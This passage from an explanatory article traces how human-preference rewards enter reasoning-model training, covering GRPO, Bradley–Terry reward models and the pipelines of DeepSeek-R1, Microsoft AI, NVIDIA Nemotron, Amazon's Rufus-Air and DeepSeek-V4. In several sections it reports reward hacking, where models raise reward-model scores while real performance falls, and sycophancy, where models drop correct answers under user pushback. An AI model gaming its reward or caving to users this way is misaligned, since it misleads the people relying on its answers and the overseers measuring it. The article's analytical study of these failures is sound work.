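# Human-preference signals in reasoning-model training built on verifiable rewards

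## Verifiable rewards, preference rewards and the points where they meet

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes dropping it. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this type of model familiar. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as solving an arithmetic problem with a known answer or writing a function that must pass a set of tests.

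Much of what people ask of an assistant, such as writing a condolence letter, can't be marked by a program. For these requests, developers still rely on judgements about which of two responses is better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert, one of the researchers who named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, writes that reasoning models "still utilize large amounts of RLHF".

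### From pretrained model to reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train it to reproduce chosen example responses. It learns the form of an answer, along with whatever other patterns the examples contain.

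In reinforcement learning the model produces its own responses, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. One response sampled for this purpose is a rollout. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ in a group of $G$ rollouts, each rollout receives an "advantage":

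$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

DeepSeek used groups of 16 rollouts. Suppose 4 of the 16 reach the right answer and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each wrong one roughly −0.58. The update pushes the model towards the correct rollouts and away from the wrong ones. Clipping limits the size of each step, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

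If all 16 rollouts succeed, or all fail, the comparison yields nothing to learn from. Trainers therefore often pick problems that the model solves 20 to 80% of the time, according to Manning's *Reasoning & Inference-Time Scaling*, a publisher's summary of Lambert's chapter. Dividing by the spread also magnifies small differences in score, which matters more here. In a group of two rollouts with different scores, the higher one gets +1 and the lower one −1, however small the difference. This does no harm with a right-or-wrong check, but if the scorer slightly favours long answers, the difference may come from length.

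### Where the score comes from

A verifiable reward is a training score that a program computes by checking a model's output against ground truth, such as whether an answer matches, a test passes or a format constraint is met. The score does not depend on tone, length or agreement with the user. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and a program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the code and confirms, among other cases, that the tenth number is 55.

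Lambert's contrasting example, an explanation of opportunity cost, contains no number to extract. Instead, developers usually use a preference reward model, which they train on human comparisons or ratings to score new responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the model on the annotators' choices.

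The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to the choices. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, with $r$ the score:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one response scores 2.0 and the other 1.0, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater will pick the first. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

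A preference label records which answer a rater chose but not why, so a reward model can learn the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues illustrate their notation with a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the second answer, which is correct but also longer and more courteous, and any of these three qualities could equally explain the choice. Pairs in which the correct answer is not the longer one can help the reward model distinguish correctness from length, unless the raters themselves tend to prefer longer answers.

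### Judges, rubrics and training on pairs

Human comparisons feeding a scalar reward model are only one way to bring preference into training.

A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a score. Its developers may or may not have trained it on human preferences, so the name alone does not indicate whose judgement its scores reflect.

A language-model judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade responses, usually against given criteria, without training it on preference labels for that job. It is cheap, and developers can change its task by changing the prompt. It keeps any leanings from its earlier training, which may well have included human preferences.

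The judge or generative reward model grades responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For example, DeepSeek's prompt for comparing two responses instructs the judge to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the candidates, assess whether each is helpful, relevant and concise, consider creativity where needed, and list missing information. The judge gives its verdict on a five-step scale.

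Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a reference copy of the model. Liu and colleagues derive DPO from the same Bradley–Terry assumption. DPO is the best-known form of contrastive preference training, the general name for training directly on such pairs.

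Preference pairs need not come from people. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes how developers of the open model OLMo 3 built most of their pairs by taking the chosen response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a very small model in the same family, Qwen3-0.6B. The only judgement in such a pair is the assumption that the larger model writes better. Training on these pairs still counts as a preference stage in the broad sense, which covers any training step whose signal comes, directly or through another model, from judgements of which response is better.

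### Length preference and sycophancy

Raters who lack time or expertise can reward a surface feature, called a rater shortcut, instead of quality, and an evaluator trained on their choices can learn to do the same.

Length preference is the tendency to score a longer response higher when it is no better. For example, when asked at what temperature water boils at sea level, one model might answer 100 °C, while another gives the same figure and adds two paragraphs on altitude, kettles and the history of the Celsius scale. A rater who scores the second response higher has shown length preference. Evaluators have built corrections for it. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, has a "style control" setting meant to separate the effect of length, formatting and tone from that of content.

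In reasoning models, output length alone is weak evidence of quality. Lambert notes that early preference training lengthened responses for marginal gains in the rankings. Longer reasoning, however, is associated with better results on hard problems, so the reasoning and the final answer need to be assessed separately.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user when the facts do not warrant it. Two forms recur in the research, and Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measure them separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In prompt deference, a claim in the prompt changes the model's answer. For example, a user writes "I think the answer is B" above a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C, and a model that would otherwise have chosen C chooses B. In conversational capitulation, the model has already answered C, but when the user replies,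 "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without offering an argument, it apologises and switches to B.

Earlier studies that Yao and colleagues review found that chat models dropped a correct answer under this kind of pushback on 10 to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. Changing an answer can also correct a mistake. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls moves from right to wrong "regressive sycophancy" and moves from wrong to right "progressive", and concentrates on the regressive kind.

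A common explanation for sycophancy is that preference training teaches models to seek approval by rewarding them for it. This is disputed because some researchers have found sycophancy in base models, which had not been trained on human ratings. Yao and colleagues conclude that the two forms have different origins, which is a good reason not to pool them.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a worked example

DeepSeek has since moved on to V4, but DeepSeek-R1 remains the pipeline that people most readily cite as "verifiable", and it is unusually well documented. The company published a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Guo, Yang and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* in September 2025.

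DeepSeek trained a separate model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by running 10,400 steps of GRPO on its base model without fine-tuning it first. The training used only verifiable rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format, and involved no human raters. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

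R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and the model did poorly on tasks other than reasoning. R1, the model for release, therefore went through four training stages.

Human preferences entered the first training step, the "cold start", only through example data: a few thousand examples used for SFT. Human annotators rewrote reasoning traces from R1-Zero in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote further traces to match, and people checked the output. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the motive "primarily product-driven" because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, but adds that the style may lead users to trust the model more than is warranted.

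During reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency, which a program computes as the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the target language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because, it argued, readers prefer the result.

DeepSeek then ran a much larger round of SFT on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning samples, which DeepSeek kept only if the answer was correct. When correctness could not be checked with rules, DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, compared the answer with a reference. DeepSeek calls this a generative reward model, though a V3 prompted with the ground truth fits the definition of a language-model judge.

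The other 200,000 or so examples covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. For these, DeepSeek reused parts of V3's fine-tuning data, along with any preferences that had shaped it. In the company's breakdown, general-domain examples make up 22% of the samples, but only about 6% of the tokens when calculated from the average lengths. Nearly all the examples were single exchanges, so they rarely show a user objecting to an answer.

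The last stage was reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning and general prompts, and it introduced preference reward models. Both versions of the paper report 1,700 steps, with general prompts and preference-based rewards used only in the final 400. Reasoning prompts kept their rule-based rewards. For general prompts, one reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it.

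DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses labelled by V3 rather than human raters. V3 judged each pair four times with the order randomised, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average margin. The paper refers to reward models that "capture human preferences", but here those preferences enter indirectly, through V3's training and the rubric.

DeepSeek also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses comparable across the dataset. The judge's prompt already asked for concision, so the company apparently did not trust that instruction to be enough. Balancing the whole dataset removes the overall link between length and winning, but a link could remain within particular kinds of prompt if longer essays won and longer factual answers lost. Neither version describes a similar precaution against rewarding answers for agreeing with the user.

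DeepSeek limited training on the preference signal to 400 steps because, as Guo and colleagues write, more "may lead to reward hacking". They support this with a training run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. They attribute such failures to systematic biases or inaccuracies in the reward model but do not identify them. The run is good evidence that the model learned to exploit the reward model, but it does not show whether it did so through length or flattery. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) offers a different explanation for why preference rewards came late, which is that they were feasible only once earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. This is compatible with DeepSeek's stated reason, reward hacking.

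Scores after each stage roughly indicate what that stage contributed. The AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard benchmarks use a language model, here GPT-4-Turbo, to compare responses. AlpacaEval's score corrects for response length.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, %) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
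| ArenaHard (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

The last stage added about 25 points on AlpacaEval and under 2 on AIME. The preference rewards may not explain all of these gains, because the same stage included 1,300 steps without them. But the earlier round of rule-based reinforcement learning had barely moved AlpacaEval and had lowered ArenaHard, so the preference rewards probably produced most of the improvement. Some of the ArenaHard gain may also come from optimizing for the benchmark itself, because V3 labelled the 66,000 pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format.

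The cold-start result is more surprising. The model from that stage scored about 25 points higher on AlpacaEval than R1-Zero, a gain as large as the final stage's, with no preference reward model involved. Part of the gap arose because the benchmark's judge received only the final summary, and R1-Zero's summaries gave only the answer. Even so, a few thousand examples written to suit readers had a large effect, and an audit that counted only reward models would miss them.

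R1 was trained with verifiable rewards for reasoning and partly with preference rewards for nearly everything else. This raises the questions of how much preference signal remains in the pipelines of 2025 and 2026, what form it takes, and whether it brings back length preference and sycophancy.

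## Reports of pipelines that still train a reward model on human preferences

Microsoft AI and NVIDIA still collect human judgements and train reward models on them, including for reasoning models they released in late 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek instead took the preference labels for R1 from its own language model. Amazon's Rufus-Air uses a reward model that another developer had already published.

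Developers' own papers are good evidence that a pipeline includes a preference-reward stage and of how that stage works, but poor evidence of how much of the finished model's behaviour it causes. Few developers train the same model with and without the preference reward, which would measure this, or even publish scores from just before and just after the stage.

### How Microsoft AI turns ratings into a reward

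Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, describes a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. The company trained it without distillation from other developers' models, so it should not have inherited their preference training that way.

Microsoft AI used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models and later merged them. One specialises in science, mathematics and competitive coding, one in agentic work such as repairing software with tools, and one in helpfulness and safety. Microsoft AI used human ratings mainly in training the third.

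Microsoft AI trains its reward model by fine-tuning a version of its own base model to predict human scores. Annotators from several outside vendors see a prompt with several responses side by side and score each from 1 to 5. The input is the conversation $c$ followed by the responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$, and the target output is the list of scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, written as text. The reward model learns from ratings rather than the pairwise choices used to train a Bradley–Terry model.

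Giving the reward model all the responses together helps it apply the same standard to each. But it writes the scores one after another, and every score after the first is noisier. Microsoft AI therefore runs the reward model $k$ times, rotating the order so that each response comes first once, and uses only the first score from each run. For four responses, the orders are 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2 and 4-1-2-3.

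The reward is not that score itself. Before the reward model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each of the five possible scores, and the probability of a 5 becomes the reward:

$$R_{\text{RM}}(c, y_i) = P(s_i = 5)$$

Microsoft AI found that this gave a more stable training signal than the alternatives it tried. It can also rank responses differently from their expected scores. Suppose the reward model gives response A a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 2, and response B a 20% chance of a 5 and an 80% chance of a 4. B has the higher expected score, 4.2 against 3.8, but A gets the higher reward, 0.6 against 0.2, because the reward is the probability of a 5. A response that some annotators love and others dislike can therefore get a higher reward than one that nearly all of them consider good.

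If annotators tend to give 5s to long or flattering answers, the reward model is trained to predict 5s for such answers. Microsoft AI applied a published method to counter "relevant biases in our training data", but it does not list the biases. It also had annotators rate responses that the model produced during training and compared their ratings with the reward model's. This check is useful because a model that has learned to exploit its reward model will produce responses unlike those in the original data.

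### Priority order and gating

The helpfulness and safety specialist gets its reward from the human-preference model, language-model judges, and programs that check requirements such as "use fewer than 10 words". The judges usually work from rubrics, and Microsoft AI can adjust them without waiting for new human data.

These rewards use different scales, and the spread of scores varies from prompt to prompt. Simply adding them up would let the reward with the largest numbers dominate, regardless of its importance. Microsoft AI instead combines them using one of two rules, depending on the type of prompt.

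The first rule is a priority order, which the company calls lexicographic reward shaping. A lower-priority reward counts only when all the rollouts in a group have the same score on the higher-priority ones. For instruction following, the instruction checks take priority over the preference model.

Suppose a user asks for a summary in fewer than 50 words and the model produces four rollouts. The table applies GRPO's advantage formula to them, first when all four are short enough and then when rollout A is too long. The scores are invented for illustration.

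| Rollout | Preference score | Advantage if all four pass | Advantage if only A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | +1.30 | −1.73 |
| B | 0.35 | −0.45 | +0.58 |
| C | 0.50 | +0.52 | +0.58 |
| D | 0.21 | −1.36 | +0.58 |

If all four pass, the word count doesn't distinguish them, so the update depends entirely on the preference model's scores. If A fails, those scores have no effect, so training pushes the model away from A, even though A has the highest preference score, and equally towards C and D.

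GRPO magnifies small differences in score, so when all four summaries pass and are equally good, a slight bias in the reward model towards longer or warmer summaries can determine the whole update.

The preference model's influence therefore depends on how often rollouts tie. Microsoft AI keeps only instruction-following prompts that are difficult but solvable, which should make ties less common early in training. Ties should become more common as the model learns to satisfy the checks. For instructions that need a judge, Microsoft AI averages the judge's verdicts over several passes. Exact ties between averages should be rare, so the preference model may have little effect on those prompts. Without figures for how often ties occur, nobody outside the company can work out what share of the updates the preference model controls.

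The other rule, gating, requires a response to reach a minimum level on a higher-priority reward before lower-priority rewards apply. The main case is safety. If a safety judge decides that a response breaks Microsoft's policies, the response gets the minimum reward, however well written it is.

Microsoft AI justifies the gate with an audit of training responses. The preference model still gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of the responses that violated policy. Under a weighted average, many of these responses would have kept a positive reward. The audit also found only a modest correlation (0.29) between expected safety ratings and the verdicts on policy compliance.

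The audit shows that a good preference score did not guarantee safety, even with a reward model trained exclusively on human ratings. It does not establish that the preference model favoured violations, because Microsoft AI does not give a figure for responses that complied to compare with the 87.8%. The company could correct for unsafe responses that scored well because it had a separate safety judge, but a gate cannot protect against a fault that no judge has been built to detect.

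Microsoft AI has taken some steps against sycophancy. In its style guide, it asks for warmth without sycophancy and rules out sycophantic introductions, and separate judges grade responses for style. Its honesty training includes questions based on a false premise, which require the model to resist a claim in the prompt, and penalizes confident errors most heavily. The honesty data also covers well-known and obscure facts, but none of these categories is aimed at the model's tendency to give in to a user during a conversation.

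### How much of this reaches the merged model

To merge the three specialists, Microsoft AI collected responses from each and used them for supervised fine-tuning of a single model.

| Type of example | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic tasks | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

Helpfulness and safety account for a third of the examples but a fiftieth of the text. By these figures, the average science or coding example is roughly 26 times as long as the average helpfulness or safety example. DeepSeek-R1's large fine-tuning round had a similar imbalance.

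Neither the share of examples nor the share of tokens measures influence. Microsoft AI found that the balance between numbers of examples mattered and that the tiny share of tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety in practice. This is consistent with the large effect of R1's small cold-start set. A model may need relatively little text to learn a style of answering.

After the merger, a short round of reinforcement learning reuses the helpfulness and safety recipe to improve safety and style and to reduce unnecessary refusals. Training therefore uses the preference model twice, first on the specialist whose responses the merged model imitates and then, at the end, on the merged model itself.

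Microsoft AI kept some science and coding problems in this last round because performance on complex reasoning tasks slowly declined without them. This is a rare direct observation of a side effect, but it covers the whole mixture of rewards and doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings.

### NVIDIA's reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA's series of papers on its open Nemotron models shows how one developer has redesigned its preference stage several times. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the fullest account of the reward model. The paper describes a small reasoning model with 31.6 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token.

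The reward model is far larger than the model it trains. NVIDIA built it from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, by turning that model into a generative reward model. It reads a conversation and two candidate responses and writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each response. It then gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

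NVIDIA trained it with GRPO. The reward for each set of predictions is:

$$R = -\Big(|\hat{h}_1 - h_1| + |\hat{h}_2 - h_2| + |\hat{q} - q| + 10F\Big)$$

A hat marks a prediction, and the same letter without a hat is the recorded label. The two helpfulness scores are $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the ranking is $q$. $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise, so a formatting error is penalized ten times as heavily as an error of one point.

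Suppose the labels give the two responses scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2. If the reward model predicts scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3, it loses one point for the second score and one for the ranking, so its reward is −2. A formatting error would reduce this to −12. Predictions that match the labels exactly receive the maximum reward of 0.

A program can compute this reward by subtraction, just as it can check the answer to a sum, but the reward measures agreement with a human judgement. If an annotator preferred a response only because it was longer, the reward model gets the highest reward for preferring it too. NVIDIA cites research in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. Better generalisation helps with responses unlike those in the training data, but it does not correct wrong labels.

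The labels came from HelpSteer3 (a public preference dataset), a commercially usable subset of Chatbot Arena votes, and a synthetic blend of safety examples, so most but perhaps not all of the signal reflects human preferences. NVIDIA included each pair of responses in both orders so that the reward model could not learn to favour a position.

### Sixteen comparisons instead of 120

During reinforcement learning, Nano produces 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every response with every other would take 120 comparisons, since

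$$\binom{16}{2} = \frac{16 \times 15}{2} = 120$$

NVIDIA instead arranges the 16 responses in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons. Each response appears in two comparisons, once in first position and once in second, and its base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

When two responses receive the same helpfulness score, the ranking $s_r$ separates them:

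$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5)$$

If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 2, the scores become 5.5 and 2.5. This three-point gap is three times the gap between responses that score 5 and 4 outright. Averaging over two comparisons reduces the effect.

The tie-breaker also does not allow ties. If the ranking is a whole number, it can never be 3.5, so two equally helpful responses always end up at least a point apart. The method needs some difference to learn anything, but a surface feature is most likely to decide the ranking in these cases.

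The reward model receives only the final answers, not the reasoning. Responses still grew longer in this stage, mostly in the reasoning, so NVIDIA added length controls.

### Where NVIDIA puts the preference stage

Developers usually call reinforcement learning against a preference reward model reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). NVIDIA has kept this stage in most of its recent models but has changed where it comes in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describe the Cascade models, which are trained in a sequence of stages, each devoted to one kind of task. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) cover the larger models in the main line. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a later, compressed model for personal computers.

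| Model | Where the preference reward acts |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Between two rounds of training on verifiable rewards |
| Nemotron-Cascade | First, before instruction-following training |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Fourth of seven stages, before long-context, coding and software-engineering training |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Throughout the main round of reinforcement learning, then alone in a final round |
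| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mainly in a separate chat model that then teaches the final one |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Alongside verifiable rewards, then in a separate teacher model |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | After compression, along with agentic training |

The order of the stages matters because every later stage changes the same parameters. Later training could remove a habit learned in an early preference stage, while a habit learned in the final stage goes straight into the released model. *Nemotron-Cascade* argues that its sequential training resists catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training. If so, unwanted habits from an early preference stage could also persist.

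The developers trained the first Cascade model on human preferences before instruction following. For the second, they trained instruction following first, then tool use and scientific reasoning, and then combined what the model had learned before turning to human preferences. Three more stages followed, two of them for coding and software engineering. The order changed within one line of models in about three months, which suggests that the field has not settled on where a preference stage belongs.

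For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA used the preference reward more continuously, with a reward model scoring responses throughout the main round of reinforcement learning. That round mixed 21 task environments, which also covered mathematics, coding and tool use. NVIDIA then ran a final round with the preference reward alone. The preference data again included HelpSteer3 and arena votes, along with some newly collected human preferences. The reward model could also follow written principles, which NVIDIA used to guide Nemotron's answers about safety and its own identity.

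*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) reports that larger and more capable models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model is smaller or less capable than the model being trained. Generative reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so the developers built a new reward model from Ultra itself and trained it on more data.

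They used the reward model to train a specialised chat model through several rounds of RLHF. After each round, they tested the chat model on internal benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and selected new data to address them. Because the reward model could follow different principles, they could change what it rewarded without retraining it. When there were several principles, it judged each one separately, but only its overall scores served as rewards.

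The human contribution is harder to trace when a reward model learns from human ratings and then judges by a developer's written principles, because its overall score reflects both and does not show how much each contributed.

The chat model then acted as one of more than ten teachers in on-policy distillation. In this method, the student model generates a response, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. Training raises the student's probability for tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it for the others. The final model can acquire a preference for a certain tone or length this way without a reward model scoring any of its responses.

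The developers also used RLHF data in training another teacher, which specialised in instruction following and factual accuracy, so a search limited to stages labelled "chat" would miss this use. They describe the data as protection against "behavioral collapse" and overfitting to the training tasks. The preference reward served partly to keep answers helpful while stricter rewards changed other behaviour.

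### Labels that hide a preference reward

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super, which appeared in October 2026, with verifiable rewards and RLHF together. Either a verifier or a reward model scored each response, depending on the task. NVIDIA then trained a separate "alignment teacher", primarily with RLHF.

This time NVIDIA's reward model compared all of the teacher's responses to a prompt with the same response from Gemma 4 31B-it, a strong open model from Google, instead of comparing each with its neighbours in a circle. The reward was the average of scores on separate criteria instead of one overall score. NVIDIA also added newly collected preference data and put more weight on preventing the model from mixing languages.

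The alignment teacher supplied 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second, which NVIDIA aimed at chat quality and vision. The batch sizes and step counts imply a total of about 15,000 of some 56,000 prompts. This share doesn't show how much the released model's manner depends on distillation from this teacher, because the student had already trained on preference rewards beforehand.

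NVIDIA uses the name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) for some stages that also train on human-preference signals. It calls the checkpoint from the joint stage the "text-RLVR checkpoint", although that stage included RLHF. It also called the main round for Nemotron 3 Super RLVR, even though the preference reward model was in use. Readers who searched these papers for a stage called RLHF would think the preference signal enters later than it does.

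NVIDIA describes the post-training of the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as supervised fine-tuning followed by RLVR, with no alignment teacher or later distillation stage. Read literally, this means Lightning had no preference reward, which is likely but not certain given how NVIDIA uses the term "RLVR" for the larger model.

Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, also from October 2026, began as a checkpoint from the 3.5 Super family. NVIDIA compressed it from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion so that it would eventually fit into 24 GB of memory. It then used further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to recover accuracy lost in compression and to improve the model's work as an agent. For RLHF, NVIDIA reused the reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra, in a version also trained to reason more briefly.

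Reusing one large reward model for several products saves a great deal of work, but the products can then share its errors. If the Ultra reward model scores a certain kind of answer too highly, models of quite different sizes may learn to produce it. Finding the same tendency in all of them would not count as independent evidence about human raters.

### Rufus-Air and its borrowed reward model

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) describe an eight-stage recipe that turns GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, into a reasoning model using public data and open components. The last stage is RLHF, which they define as reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. They collected no new human labels for this stage.

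Rufus-Air's preference stage takes its reward from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open preference reward model with 8 billion parameters. Any human judgement in that stage therefore comes from the data used to train the reward model, as do any shortcuts the model learned. Amazon's developers could test the finished reward model, but they had no part in writing its annotators' instructions or choosing which responses to compare.

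They order the stages by how easily a model could game each reward. Mathematics and coding come first because a program can check the results reliably. The preference reward comes last so that the model has less time to learn to exploit it. Instruction following comes early even though it uses a language-model judge, because the task is close to what the model can already do and the judge leaves little to exploit.

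Chang and colleagues wanted this last stage to produce concise, helpful and harmless answers, partly because answers had grown longer in earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. They considered prompts from three public human-preference datasets and scored each dataset's chosen and rejected responses with the Skywork model.

| Collection | Usable pairs | Average length of chosen responses (tokens) | Average length of rejected responses (tokens) |
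|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 1,055 | 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 439 | 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | 79 | 73 |

The chosen responses are longer on average in all three, and about 70% longer in the arena votes. Arena votes and HelpSteer3 are also the public sources that NVIDIA uses. These averages don't establish a preference for length, because the longer answers may have been better, but a reward model trained on such pairs could easily learn one.

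Choosing the prompts was difficult. HelpSteer3 had the widest gap in score between chosen and rejected responses, but the reward model could not reliably score responses to its more complex prompts. In training, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts about following instructions or using tools were also unsuitable because the reward model could not accurately score whether a response had met complicated requirements. The unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made coding and instruction following worse.

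Chang and colleagues used the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts that remained after they removed examples with empty or otherwise defective responses. Rufus-Air generated new responses to these prompts, and the Skywork model scored them, with a penalty for excessive length, so this training did not use the old responses or human labels.

The choice of reward model for Rufus-Air conflicts with a finding in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* that exploitation was greatest when the reward model was weaker than the model in training. Rufus-Air has about 13 times as many parameters as its reward model, though it uses only 12 billion of them for each token. The Amazon team acknowledges that a higher score does not always mean a better response. The released model comes from iteration 29 of the run, so it had fairly little time to learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

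Because this stage is separate and comes last, Chang and colleagues could measure the model immediately before and after it. The win rate on the hard prompts in Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 83.06% to 89.05%, and the win rate on creative writing rose from 38.56% to 52.97%. Other abilities hardly changed. The score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, went from 80.0 to 80.7, and the AIME 2025 score stayed at 90.0.

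This is a cleaner comparison than DeepSeek's stage-by-stage scores for R1, because most steps in R1's last stage used no preference rewards. It supports the view that a preference stage mainly changes open-ended answers and leaves checkable skills largely unchanged. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the length penalty. The developers also monitored the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard prompts during training, so the benchmark was not entirely independent of the run. The higher win rate could also reflect writing that suits the benchmark's judge rather than better writing.

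The gain in creative writing also started from a low score. GLM-4.5-Air, the version finished and released by the base model's developers, scores 60.3% on the same test, about seven points above Rufus-Air.

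## Reports of pipelines that use judges and rubrics, or no preference stage

Microsoft AI, NVIDIA and Amazon all reward open-ended answers with reward models trained at least partly on human ratings. Other developers have a language model grade such answers against written criteria. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, has mostly left open-ended conversation out of reinforcement learning. These choices reduce the number of human labels developers need, but a language model's grades also reflect preferences from its own training.

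### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two reasoning models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek trains a specialist for each domain with SFT and then GRPO, and distils the specialists into one model. It uses rules or test cases to grade tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, it no longer uses the kind of scalar reward model it trained for R1.

A request for a condolence letter illustrates the replacement. The training data pair the prompt with a rubric, which might require the letter to name the person who died and avoid giving advice. The model writes several letters, then acts as a generative reward model, reasoning about each letter against the rubric before scoring it. GRPO turns the scores into advantages and updates the model. DeepSeek also applies reinforcement learning to the judging, so the same parameters learn both to write and to grade.

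V4's training therefore skips the step in which another model labels pairs for a reward model. V3 did this labeling for R1. DeepSeek curates the rubric-guided data but does not say whether people or models write the rubrics.

DeepSeek says the method needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but gives no number and does not describe what the annotators do. Training V4 to judge through reinforcement learning requires some standard for a good judgement. The annotations probably provide it, as recorded labels did for Nemotron 3 Nano's reward model. If so, V4 still learns from human preferences and uses its own reasoning to extend them to cases that no annotator saw. DeepSeek could check a small set for rater shortcuts more thoroughly than tens of thousands of votes, but fewer other examples would dilute any shortcut that the check missed.

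The obvious objection is that a model grading its own writing will reward its own habits. GRPO removes part of this problem. Suppose the judge adds a bonus $b$ to every response that sounds like its own. All the responses in a group come from the same model, so the mean rises by $b$ as well and the spread stays the same:

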